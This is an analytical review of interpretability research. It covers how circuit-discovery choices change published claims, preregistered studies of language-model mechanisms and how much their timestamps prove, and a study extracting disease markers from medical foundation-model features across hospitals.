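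Mahale writes that the two most common claims contradict each other, but the counts suggest that both could be accurate, because they describe circuits of different sizes and a small circuit can lie entirely inside a large one. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections, almost a third of the model's total, led to the same claim, and the only common claim that fits circuits of that size is the one about early layers. These circuits therefore provide at least two-thirds of the support for that claim. The claim about late layers comes from small circuits, and 2,492 specifications produced circuits of just ten connections.

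Comparing only circuits of equal size avoids this problem. When Mahale did so and also dropped size from the claim, the dominant layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs. That average includes circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which never disagreed, probably because they include so much of the model that the program had only one possible answer. At every smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed under the original wording of the claim. Researchers usually want a small circuit because a large one explains little, so 27% probably understates the disagreement they would face.

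### What the registered plan exposed

Before the main run, Mahale registered the grid, the threshold for each hypothesis, and the program that writes the claims. The main prediction was that the whole confidence interval for the flip rate would be above 20%. Mahale also drafted two abstracts, one for each possible direction of the result, and kept a dated log of deviations, noting whether each decision came before or after the result it affected.

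Mahale wrongly predicted that claims from discovered circuits would be about as unstable as claims from random sets of connections of the same sizes. With all sizes pooled, the flip rate was 73.2% for the discovered circuits and 67.7% for the random sets, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Taken at face value, this would mean that searching for a circuit gives a less stable claim than picking connections at random.

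Discovered circuits had a higher overall flip rate than random ones, but among circuits of equal size they were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%. The overall rate for random circuits is lowered by the large ones, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components and the program always gives it the same claim. The registered rule required Mahale to report that the prediction had failed, but it still allowed an accurate explanation of the failure. Mahale reported both sets of figures and the reason they pointed in opposite directions.

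The plan also made a software fault visible. One of the seven scoring quantities crashed in all 220 of its runs because of an error in the library that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) released with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Mahale did not repair the error because the library was part of what the study was testing. If the seven quantities had not been registered, an analyst could have dropped the broken one and reported only six, and readers would not have known that a documented method did not run on the library's own standard task.

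### Discarded specifications and a home-made yardstick

Of the specifications, 52.3% produced no circuit because none met the registered threshold. This happened to only 0.3% of the specifications that judged a circuit by comprehensiveness (how much performance falls without it), but to 77.9% of those that used sufficiency (how well it performs alone). Comprehensiveness accounted for a quarter of the grid but 52% of the claims. It also supplied more than three-quarters of the pairs behind the 59.4% figure in the table, so that figure mostly describes disagreement under one metric. Mahale had seen the imbalance in a small trial and disclosed it before locking the plan, so it was not an explanation added after the results. The imbalance still makes the headline figure hard to apply to analysts who prefer another metric.

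The flip rate also depends on the program that writes the claims. A program that gave every circuit the same description would produce a flip rate of zero, and one that listed every connection would produce a rate near 100%. Mahale chose the categories and the 20% threshold, and no reviewers approved them in advance. Moving the boundaries between the size categories leaves the flip rate between 70% and 77%, but dropping size from the claim lowers it to 57%. The finding that no claim reached 80% support is more robust than any particular flip rate because it held for both types of claim Mahale tried, at three levels of detail each.

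Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the paper 12 August. This timing gives limited assurance because, as with other experiments that need little compute, the date on the plan cannot rule out earlier private runs.

These specifications may not all be trying to answer the same question. Miller and colleagues found that circuit scores change with seemingly trivial details of how researchers replace the removed signals, and concluded that these details partly determine which task the circuit has to perform. Analysts who replace a signal with zero may therefore be measuring something different from analysts who replace it with its value on another sentence, much like the teams who read the football question differently. An option can appear in a published paper and still be unsuitable for some purposes. Some of the 73.2% is disagreement about the model, but some is probably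 there because nobody had defined the question precisely enough.

Mahale studied one model and one task, and has registered but not yet run a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160m. Other work suggests that the instability of the circuits, at least, is not limited to this case. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of the larger Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the data 100 times, paraphrased prompts and varied the settings, and found that small changes often produced very different circuits. They did not turn the circuits into written claims, so their results do not show whether the descriptions would have changed as often.

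### Different circuits for the same job

Two circuits in Mahale's grid typically share only 4% of their connections. This may not matter if the circuits do the same job. The flip rate would then reflect which of many equivalent circuits an analyst found.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rarer words for others. The circuits for rare words were larger in most of the models, and circuits from the same frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits from different ranges. These differences suggested specialisation, but connections found only with rare words improved copying of common words almost as much. Connections shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits'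 performance in all but the smallest model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow two different rules. The tests detected the difference in six networks that used different components for each rule.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately searched for alternative circuits on the same model and task as Mahale. After finding one circuit, the researchers repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet the model chose the right name every time with either circuit left on and all other connections switched off. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) listed every possible explanation of some very small networks and found that several circuits, and several algorithms, could meet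 the field's criteria for explaining the same behaviour.

Mahale's answer to this reply is a measurement of whether the circuits succeed on the same sentences. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of sentences even if their mistakes are unrelated, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

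Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but their kappa was 0.015, barely above the zero expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The measurement does not settle the matter. The smallest circuits, which have ten connections and make up a third of those in the study, picked the right name only about 51% of the time, little better than guessing. They disagree because they barely perform the task. The most accurate circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences, so their kappa is low only because their few mistakes fell on different sentences. Chen and colleagues' two circuits made no mistakes, so the formula would give zero divided by zero even though they agreed on every answer. A better test would keep only the circuits that perform the task well and apply transfer tests like those Bayat Makou and colleagues used.

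Even if the accurate circuits turned out to be interchangeable, a claim about where the model does the task would still be unsafe. If an early-layer circuit and a late-layer circuit can each do the task, finding one shows that it is sufficient, but not that the model does the task there. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, reached the same conclusion from preregistered interventions on Mamba, a family of language models with a different design from GPT-2. They selected components that respond strongly to the start of a text, and removing them badly damaged the model's predictions. Removing another set that shared only 13 of 254 components with the first did at least as much damage. They had predicted that at least three of four other measures would pick out largely the same components, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, and they reported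 that the prediction had failed.

An analyst can also run the search under many configurations and keep only the connections that appear in more than half of the resulting circuits, as Parekh proposes in *The Parliament in the Model*. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this can work even when the circuits overlap very little. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 of the circuits they found for the task, but those 11 alone were enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time. However, the model may not need every connection that recurs across circuits. Chen and colleagues narrowed the 11 down to three that still gave the right name 86.7% of the time on their own, yet when they removed any one of the three from the full model, the model's accuracy stayed above 99%.

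## Interpretability papers that registered their predictions

Mahale registered predictions about how much different analyses of one model would disagree. Other interpretability researchers have registered predictions about the models themselves and published the ones that failed.

An informal forerunner dates from 2023, when a team was studying a small network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Each member wrote down predictions before seeing the results, to avoid feeling afterwards that they had known them all along. Before publishing, the team invited readers to make predictions too. One question was how likely it was that a simple probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Another was whether the team would conclude that the network combined two policies, one heading for the cheese and one for the top-right corner. A measurement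 could settle the first question, but the second depended on the team's own later judgement.

By 2026 several preprints had also registered thresholds and decision rules. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) registered 81 predictions about merged models, which researchers make by adding the changes from two fine-tuned models to the original. When a merged model fails, researchers often blame interference, the part of its activity that is not the sum of the two changes. Zhu removed all of the interference, but none of the failed merges recovered enough to meet the registered standard. Zhu reported that two of the paper's three headline expectations were wrong.

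*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines the automated tests that score feature labels. In one common test, a language model reads a label and decides whether the marked words in a text fit it. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that ignored the label and checked only whether the middle word was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the test's code. The preregistered follow-up did not show that this kind of flaw changes which features rank highest.

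### A rule that a model learned and lost

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a very small language model on web text for 4,400 steps and tested whether it matched the pronoun to the name in sentences such as "Sue cried because". The next pronoun should be "she", but "he" is more common in the training text. The model preferred "she" in 94% of the test sentences by step 925 but almost never did by step 3,500, although the training text still contained the evidence for matching pronouns to names. When trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which "she" follows a girl's name much more often, the model kept matching them in all nine runs.

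Li and Sreedhar suspected that the habit of writing "he" had displaced the rule. They tracked a margin inside the model's predictions:

margin = average of [log p(she) − log p(he)]

The average covers sentences with a girl's name, so a positive margin means the rule is dominant. They predicted that the margin would cross zero within 100 training steps of the collapse in accuracy. It did so in two of the three web runs, with both events at step 2,800 in one and at steps 2,900 and 3,000 in the other. The third run did not count because its margin never reached the registered minimum of 0.5.

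The prediction came true, but it was not risky in Popper's sense, because the result was probable whether or not the explanation was right. Li and Sreedhar count a sentence as correct when log p(she) is greater than log p(he). The margin is the average difference between these two log probabilities, apparently over the same held-out sentences. If accuracy falls from nearly all sentences to nearly none, the margin will almost inevitably cross zero at about the same time.

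The model also kept completing "Tom cried because" with "he", which suggests that it could still handle such sentences, although a model that always wrote "he" would pass this check too. In an analysis they label post hoc, Li and Sreedhar found that the name's gender had become hard to read from the model's activity at the point where it predicts the pronoun. This suggests that the model no longer used the name to choose the pronoun, rather than using it and having a stronger habit override the result.

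The experiments on the training text were riskier. Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories. As they had predicted, changing every instance destroyed the rule in all three runs. They then tried the reverse, adding documents in which "she" followed a girl's name to the web text. They predicted that the rule would recover once such examples were as dense as in TinyStories, but it did not recover in any run, even at three times that density.

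The asymmetry in the paper's subtitle, "Asymmetric Control of Which Rules Survive Pretraining", comes from this failed prediction. Without the registration, readers would not have known that the asymmetry was a surprise and needed its own test.

They did run one such test. About a third of the added evidence had arrived after the collapse, which might have been too late, so they registered an amendment and gave new runs all of the added evidence by step 2,400. They predicted this would work, but it failed again. One run reached perfect accuracy while it was receiving the added evidence, then lost the rule once the evidence stopped.

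### Keeping score

Li and Sreedhar list every registered prediction in a ledger:

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data (pilot) | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Which rules survive | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Publicly released models | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Theory of the survival threshold | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Margin and mechanism | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
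| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
| Destroying the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 |

A prediction is unscoreable if the experiment fails a validity gate, a condition that a run or group of runs must meet before the result counts. One gate requires that an edit to the training text not damage unrelated abilities. When Li and Sreedhar changed 64.5% of the pronouns, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted. But in two of the runs the model got worse at choosing between "a" and "an", so they classed two predictions as unscoreable that would otherwise have passed.

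This gate works like the outcome-neutral checks in a registered report. The gate on the margin is less neutral, because it requires the margin to reach 0.5 at some point in training, and a run in which the added evidence has little effect is likely to fall short. All three runs at the triple dose fell short, so a prediction about the margin that might have failed could not be scored.

A falsifier is a result that the researchers agree in advance would count against a whole claim. Fewer than two of the three runs recovered at the larger doses, which triggered the falsifier for restoration. A single run triggered the falsifier for the mechanism. Li and Sreedhar had assumed that accuracy would end below 50% in every web run, but in one it ended at 77%.

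"Two of seven" does not mean that the other five claims survived a serious test, because an untriggered falsifier can be very weak evidence for a claim. Both predictions of the survival threshold theory failed, but its falsifier required nearly the opposite of the predicted pattern, with the best-supported rules lost and the worst-supported ones intact. The timing falsifier could not be triggered at all, because too few runs passed the margin gate.

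The totals also depend on what counts as one prediction. The main prediction about restoration failed, but its clause about the margin has a separate row in the ledger and passed. For the first experiments on destroying and restoring the pronoun rule, counting by ledger row gives six successes out of nine scoreable predictions, while counting the predictions as originally registered gives five out of eight.

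Li and Sreedhar committed their scoring program before reading the results. For the editing experiments, they also wrote a second program from the text of the plan, without using the first program's code, and required the two to agree on made-up data. This catches plans that two readers could interpret differently.

They also trained 18 models from three random seeds they had reserved, and registered two predictions about these models. They had not looked at any of the models when they submitted the paper, so the models could provide a clean replication, although outsiders have to trust that nobody has looked.

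### Five models and one wrong sign

Interpretability researchers often assume that once they have found where a model makes a decision, they can change the decision there. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested this on mathematical solutions that were correct except for one plus or minus sign. They collected these, along with fully correct solutions, from five open models calculating determinants and integrating by parts.

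The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the sign it eventually wrote at each layer. They then looked for a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to "minus" and subtracted it at a few late layers, to see whether a wrongly written minus would change to a plus.

They used 1,000 discovery cases to choose the layers, the direction and the thresholds. Another 2,253 cases were for the test. Between 31 August and 15 September 2026 they froze one plan for each model, plus a separate plan for Llama's integrals. With each plan they committed the untouched test cases and the list of layers. Each plan made the same six predictions, but the thresholds varied between models:

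| Prediction | Example of a threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written sign's lead peaks in late layers | Mistral: at least 40% of determinant errors and 60% of integral errors | 52.1% and 55.7% | Near-miss |
| The chosen layers push towards the written sign | Llama: average push above 0 at both layers | 1.07 and 1.72 | Confirmed |
| One direction separates minus from plus | Qwen: minus cases score lower at both layers | Reversed | Miss |
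| Removing the direction weakens the written sign | Gemma: average change of −1.5 or lower, and at least 30% of cases beat a random comparison | −1.235 and 26.2% | Near-miss |
| The sign signal also affects correct answers | Mistral: at least 40% of correct answers break | 73.8% | Confirmed |
| Steering flips errors, except in Phi | Phi: at most 10% flip | 4.1% | Confirmed |

Agarwal and colleagues tested each case against each threshold only once, and they report that 23 of 29 predictions succeeded. The other six were four near-misses for Gemma, one near-miss for Mistral, and one outright miss for Qwen. The total is 29 rather than 30 (six for each of five models) because they withdrew one of Gemma's thresholds on the day they registered it, before taking any measurements.

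Their main result concerns Phi, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft that had the most sharply localised decisions of the five models. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 97% of the determinant errors with a clear decision and 100% of the integral ones. But steering flipped only 5 of 122 wrong minus signs on determinants and 3 of 68 on integrals. The same method flipped 13 of 14 on integrals in Llama, so the method can work. They had predicted in their plan that Phi would resist steering.

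This prediction may have been less risky than it sounds. On Phi's discovery cases, steering flipped 1 of 51 signs on determinants and 1 of 40 on integrals. If Agarwal and colleagues ran these tests before they wrote the plan, the held-out test confirmed a pattern they had already seen. That is still a proper use of held-out data, since it shows that the pattern was not a chance result in the discovery cases.

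The score of 23 out of 29 is somewhat generous. It includes Llama's steering prediction, which Agarwal and colleagues label exploratory. It also includes Phi's prediction about late layers, although Phi reached 92.2% on integrals against a threshold of 95%. This counted as a success because Phi's plan had a rule for pooling the two tasks, whereas Mistral's prediction was scored as a near-miss because of its shortfall on integrals. Without the exploratory prediction, and with Phi's shortfall treated like Mistral's, the score would be 21 out of 28. The labels are uneven too. The signs separated in the wrong order at the main layers in both Gemma and Qwen, but Agarwal and colleagues labeled Gemma's result a near-miss and Qwen's a miss.

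Some of the thresholds were also loose. Gemma would count as steerable if as few as 5% of its errors flipped, and Phi would count as resistant if up to 10% did, so a flip rate of 7% would have confirmed either prediction. The actual rates, 27.3% for Gemma and 4.1% for Phi, were far enough apart that this overlap did not affect the result.

A more serious problem is that the paper gives conflicting accounts of which layers the researchers froze for Gemma. The appendix on preregistration lists layers 55 and 58, says the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60, and attributes Gemma's near-misses to keeping to the plan. The main text, however, says layers 58 and 60 were frozen on discovery data. Gemma's only confirmed prediction was about steering, with 18 flips, and this count matches a run that another appendix places at layers 58 and 60. If the held-out data guided the choice of those layers,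 Gemma's steering result was not a true held-out test. The frozen files should show which layers the researchers chose before seeing the held-out data.

In their discussion, Agarwal and colleagues offer an explanation that the plans do not cover. They suggest that layers which always push towards minus are easy to steer, while layers which amplify whatever sign the model has already chosen resist steering. But they classify Llama as a pure amplifier, and steering still flipped 81% of its wrong minus signs on integrals. This explanation deserves less weight than the registered result that localisation does not guarantee control.

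### Starting again after a failed prediction

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied absorption, a problem in which a sparse autoencoder uses one shared feature for a whole family of concepts, such as fruit, when it should have separate features for apple, banana and pear. Its main registered test gave the opposite of the predicted result.

They first worked out when sharing would pay. Suppose that *k* members of a family are active at once, each differs from the family's shared direction by an amount α, and every active feature costs λ. Separate features reproduce the activity exactly and cost λ*k*. A single shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

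λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

Families with a higher threshold should show less absorption. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a real model, Pythia-160m, using 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They estimated each family's threshold using its total size *K* in place of *k*, and measured absorption as the share of a family's test examples in which the same feature was the most active. Under their plan, a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower would confirm the prediction and anything above −0.3 would refute it; the correlation was +0.41.

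Family size explains much of this. Even with no absorption, when every word has its own feature, the most common feature accounts for a quarter of the examples in a family of four words and a tenth in a family of ten. For a family of *K* words, the estimated threshold also contains *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 1.33 for four words and 1.11 for ten. Small families therefore tend to score higher on both measures, which raises the correlation. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted this baseline, the correlation fell to about zero, which still did not support the theory.

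They then developed a different measure, which compares how closely the autoencoder's features match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the directions of its individual members. They used the discovery families to choose one version for layer 6 and another for layer 11. They then froze both versions and the rest of the analysis, and applied them to families they had not used before. The correlation went from −0.681 to −0.605 at layer 6 and from −0.933 to −0.914 at layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the words gave results as strong.

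The holdout makes it very unlikely that Zhang and colleagues found the new correlations by luck, but it cannot show that the new measure tests the theory. For example, the first measure's link to family size was an artefact of how they defined the measure, so it would probably have appeared in new families too. The later analysis adjusts for family size, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not matched the real and random families on word frequency and several other properties at once. They also have not tried the new measure on another model. The first measure failed on Pythia-410m as well, with a correlation of +0.49.

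Zhang and colleagues disclosed the failure in the body of the paper, where they kept the original verdict, dated their amendments and called the first result a falsification. But the abstract reports only the successful holdout, so someone who reads only the abstract will not learn that the registered test failed.

*HiPACE* tested its new measure and its theory on the same data. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) avoided this by testing a replacement measure on cases with known answers. Merin studied whether a language model works out an intermediate result, such as *a* + *b*, before it writes the final answer. Finding *a* + *b* in the model's activity with a probe is not enough to show this, because the probe itself may be combining traces of *a* and *b* that the model has only copied.

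Merin's first test compared problems that require *a* + *b* with otherwise identical problems that require *a* − *b*. If the model computes the intermediate result, the probe should read the sum more accurately in addition problems and the difference more accurately in subtraction problems. As a positive control, Merin applied the test just before the model wrote the intermediate result, when the model must already have computed it. The test failed to detect the result there because the probe could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99–100% accuracy, so its accuracy could hardly be higher for the correct result.

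Merin replaced accuracy with the share of the remaining variation in activity that each candidate explains. To set the threshold, Merin simulated 420 cases in which inputs mix without any real computation. The largest score was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to get a threshold of 0.30. The frozen test then passed two new positive controls and gave no false positives in 420 new simulations, but it later gave one false positive in a different set of 270.

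This recovery is more convincing than the one in *HiPACE*, because Merin could check whether the new test gave the right answer. A third model, meant as a control, did the arithmetic correctly only 78% of the time, below the required 80%, so Merin marked the control unscoreable and substituted another model. The substitution weakens the evidence somewhat because Merin made it after seeing that result, although the test itself was already frozen.

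Merin's plans also allow the verdict "unclear" for results between the thresholds for yes and no. When Merin applied the method to a published claim about when models compute intermediate results, several verdicts were "unclear". With only two verdicts available, Merin would have had to record each of these as a yes or a no.

### What a time stamp proves

Readers can trust a registered prediction only if they believe it came before the result. The papers in this section offer different kinds of evidence that their predictions came first.

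The simplest form of registration is a private record. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the exact second on 26 October 2026 when the researchers froze their plan, but the record of that time is in their private repository. The paper also prints a hash, a string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Any edit to the file changes the hash, so anyone who later receives the plan can check that nobody has edited it since the paper appeared. The hash does not show when the researchers wrote the plan.

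*ContextEcho* (2026) makes the same distinction. It supplies hashes for 15 registration documents and notes that these show only that the documents are intact. The evidence for the timing is the date its authors typed at the top of each document.

A public commit is better, but only if it becomes public when it is made. Git, the software in which most of these researchers keep their files, takes a commit's date from the author's computer, which the author can set to any date. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* calls the Git date an immutable mark, which is too strong. A commit is hard to backdate when other people can see and copy it, or when the hosting site keeps its own record of when it arrived. If researchers make a repository public only when they publish, readers have to take their word for the dates. The history is still useful, because readers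 can compare the plan with the paper, as with Gemma's layers.

An outside service can confirm the date of a plan. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) sent the hash of its plan to a time-stamping authority, which signs hashes together with the time it receives them, and to OpenTimestamps, a free service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. Readers can check both timestamps against records that the researchers do not control. The plan can stay secret, since the hash reveals nothing about its contents. But this secrecy lets a researcher timestamp one plan predicting that a margin will rise and another predicting that it will fall, and later publish only the one that came true.

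A public registry makes this harder, because it keeps the plan itself and outsiders can search for other plans by the same people. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, used the Open Science Framework, the registry run by the Center for Open Science. The study compares how well three models answer questions directly and after reasoning step by step, on five benchmarks, and doesn't examine the models' internals. Kurtulush registered it on 9 May 2026, after some runs had finished. The registration included a statement of foreknowledge, which disclosed that Kurtulush had already seen the accuracy of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on a set of mathematics problems and a test of general knowledge.

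This statement lets readers discount the results that were already known. Kurtulush predicted that step-by-step reasoning would help most on mathematics, and it raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points in all six combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. One of the six results was already known, but the other five support the prediction on their own. Kurtulush also predicted that reasoning might harm performance on simpler questions, but this prediction failed.

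Even an outside registry cannot rule out that researchers ran the experiment privately before registering, because a time stamp dates only the plan. Such runs often take little money or time. Kurtulush spent less than $5 on computing, Zhang and colleagues used under two hours on a graphics processor, and Li and Sreedhar could train one of their models in about half an hour. In the solid-state study, running two pilots and writing up both verdicts took about 15 minutes.

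The wording of claims about timing also matters. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) states that one decision rule was fixed before the first compressed model in the study existed. Li and Sreedhar say they registered each prediction before reading the data it concerned, so they may already have trained the models but not examined them. Both statements are useful, but readers have to trust the researchers about the timing, which they would not need to do if the test used a model released after registration.

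A failed prediction is some indirect evidence that the prediction came before the results. Li and Sreedhar predicted that they could restore the pronoun rule, and this prediction failed. They would have had little reason to predict success if they had already seen the runs in which they tried. This failure doesn't show that the 22 predictions that passed also came before their results.

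## Disease markers extracted from medical foundation models

Researchers who use a model's features to learn about disease have to test their findings on new patients. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used sparse autoencoders to search hospital records for signs that predict later illness, then looked for the same signs in patients not included in the search. They offer the results as possible disease markers.

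### From hospital records to features

The records came from 14,652 patients who had abdominal CT scans at Stanford's main hospital between 2012 and 2018. Each scan came with the radiologist's written report, and nearly all came with earlier laboratory results. The team used foundation models, which are trained on large datasets so that they can be used for many tasks, to turn each kind of record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises it. For the images they used Merlin, which Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues had trained on scans paired with radiology reports and hospital diagnosis codes (*Merlin*, 2024). They used a general text model for the reports and built their own model for the laboratory results.

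They trained one sparse autoencoder on each kind of embedding and obtained 4,285 features: 3,315 from reports, 343 from images and 627 from laboratory results. A language model labeled the features by comparing patients in whom a feature was strong with patients in whom it was absent. The label for one report feature, R85, describes cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and varices (swollen veins that often accompany it).

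The team then tested every feature against 141 later diagnoses. A scan counted as a case if the patient's first recorded diagnosis came one to four years afterwards. It counted as a control if the patient never received that diagnosis and had at least four years of follow-up. They left out all other scans. For each pair of feature and diagnosis, they fitted

log odds of the diagnosis = α + βc

Here *c* is the strength of the feature in standard deviations, and e^β is the odds ratio for each additional standard deviation.

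Pairing 4,285 features with 141 diagnoses gave 604,185 tests, so the Bonferroni correction set the significance threshold at 0.05 / 604,185, or 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. The team also required an odds ratio above 1, and 4,463 associations met both criteria.

### Reproduction depends on the number of cases

The team froze the autoencoders and extracted the same features from three other groups of patients. The first group came from the same Stanford hospital, the second from a community hospital and the third from four Mayo Clinic hospitals in another state. Too few of the Mayo patients had laboratory results, so the team could test only associations from images and reports there.

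| Cohort | Patients | Associations tested | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| First external site | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Second external site (Mayo) | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

To count as reproduced, an association had to point in the same direction and pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the results that pass. In the internal test this allowed p-values up to about 0.035, hundreds of thousands of times looser than the first threshold. A looser threshold is reasonable because the search had already narrowed 604,185 pairs to 4,463, and this one is still strict enough to rule out chance as the main explanation. If all 4,463 associations were false, about 1.7% of them, or 77, would pass in the right direction, but 3,095 did. However, many features overlap, as do many diagnoses,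 so these successes amount to far fewer than 3,095 independent confirmations.

A true association can still fail if the cohort has too few cases. For a rare diagnosis and a weak effect, the standard error of β is very roughly 1/√(number of cases). The median odds ratio in the search was 1.45, which makes β about 0.37. An effect of that size would pass the internal test's threshold about 47% of the time with 30 cases and about 95% of the time with 100.

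Holland and colleagues attribute the higher rate at the first external site to its larger cohort, but most of the site's scans did not meet the rules for cases or controls. For heart attacks, 788 cases and 2,042 controls remained from 25,803 scans. The internal test had almost as many controls (2,029) but only 142 cases. The first external site's advantage therefore came from having more cases, and its 74.3% rate does not show that the associations were stronger there. A fairer comparison would compare the number of associations each site reproduced with the number expected from its case numbers and the original odds ratios.

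### Cirrhosis and later liver cancer

R85 predicted later liver cancer in all four cohorts. The intervals below follow from the published odds ratios and p-values.

| Cohort | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 29 | 7,333 | 2.45 | 2.14–2.80 |
| Internal test | 4 | 2,450 | 2.55 | 1.80–3.61 |
| First external site | 6 | 2,579 | 1.73 | 1.45–2.06 |
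| Second external site | 27 | 6,236 | 1.64 | 1.39–1.94 |

The internal test gave the highest odds ratio, but its p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ would have narrowly missed the threshold used in the search. If that threshold had applied to every test, this result would have counted as a failed reproduction.

Four cases can be strong evidence against chance. If all four were among the 2% of scans with the strongest R85 activity, the probability of this happening by chance would be 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. But four cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. These cases are also scans, and may come from fewer than four patients. The analysis treated scans as independent even though some patients had several, so the true intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

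Selection is unlikely to explain the lower odds ratios at the external sites. The original estimate was about 13 standard errors from zero, well above the threshold of 5.4, so it did not depend on a lucky sample, and it did not shrink in the internal test. Differences in how radiologists at other sites write reports are a more likely cause. The frozen report autoencoder reconstructed embeddings less accurately at the external sites, and the odds ratios for report features generally fell there too.

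The association is real and well known, since cirrhosis is a major cause of liver cancer. An ordinary diagnosis code for cirrhosis also predicted liver cancer in these data, with odds ratios of 2.03 to 2.25. R85 therefore works as a positive control, showing that the method can recover an established marker. The marker adds little to medical knowledge, because a radiologist had already described the cirrhosis in the report.

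### What freezing the features left open

Because R85 was frozen, the team could not adjust it to suit the patients at a new hospital. The search had also fixed which associations to test and in which direction, so the team could not replace liver cancer with whichever disease R85 happened to predict at Mayo. Many interpretability papers lack these substantial protections.

A registered plan would have covered the choices made outside the autoencoder. Holland and colleagues mention no such plan and do not say when they chose the diagnoses, the confounders or the definition of reproduction. The scans ended in 2018, so the later diagnoses were probably already in the hospitals' records when the project began.

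The team chose the diagnoses without using the held-out patients. They ranked 1,278 candidates by how well the embeddings predicted them in a separate part of the discovery data, took the top 150 and removed nine by hand, leaving 141. This is a sensible way to find promising associations, but it means the reproduction rates apply to diagnoses picked because the embeddings predicted them well. It also favors the embeddings' features in a comparison with patients' past diagnosis codes. When the team used those codes in place of features, only 49.1% of the associations reproduced in the internal test.

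The definition of reproduction matters just as much. If the plan had required each new interval to include the original odds ratio, R85 would have passed the internal test and failed at both external sites. A plan would also have settled how to scale the features. The team describes standardising them with the discovery cohort's mean and standard deviation in one passage, and with each site's own in another. With site-specific scaling, a feature that varies less at one hospital will have an odds ratio closer to 1 there, even if the underlying relationship is the same, because one standard deviation is a smaller change in the feature.

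The team had the most room for choice in adjusting for confounders, which are factors such as age that make both the feature and the diagnosis more likely. For each association, they adjusted for six standard characteristics and up to ten other features, which they selected separately in each cohort. Adjusted odds ratios from Stanford and Mayo may therefore measure different things. They also excluded any feature whose correlation with the tested one was 0.35 or higher. They chose this cut-off by inspecting examples and acknowledge that the results were sensitive to it.

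After adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained in the discovery cohort. Adjustment raised R85's odds ratio for liver cancer from 2.45 to 4.07 in that cohort but lowered it from 2.55 to 2.13 in the internal test. The internal test's adjusted figure deserves little weight, because the method divides each cohort into five parts and the test had only four cases, leaving at least one part with none. For a claim about one feature and one disease, researchers could instead name the confounders in advance and use the same list in every cohort.

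### Habits that hospitals share

An association that reproduces at several hospitals is unlikely to be a fluke or a quirk of one hospital, but it may still come from something the hospitals have in common. The outcome in this study is a diagnosis code, which appears only if the patient returns, a doctor looks for the disease and someone records it. A feature that predicts any of these steps can predict the code.

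Doctors commonly screen patients with cirrhosis for liver cancer, so they find small tumours sooner than they would in other people. Some of R85's association may therefore reflect closer observation, and this part would reproduce wherever doctors follow similar guidelines. Cirrhosis does cause liver cancer, so screening can only exaggerate a true relationship here. For an unfamiliar feature, nobody knows how much of the association is due to how closely doctors monitor patients.

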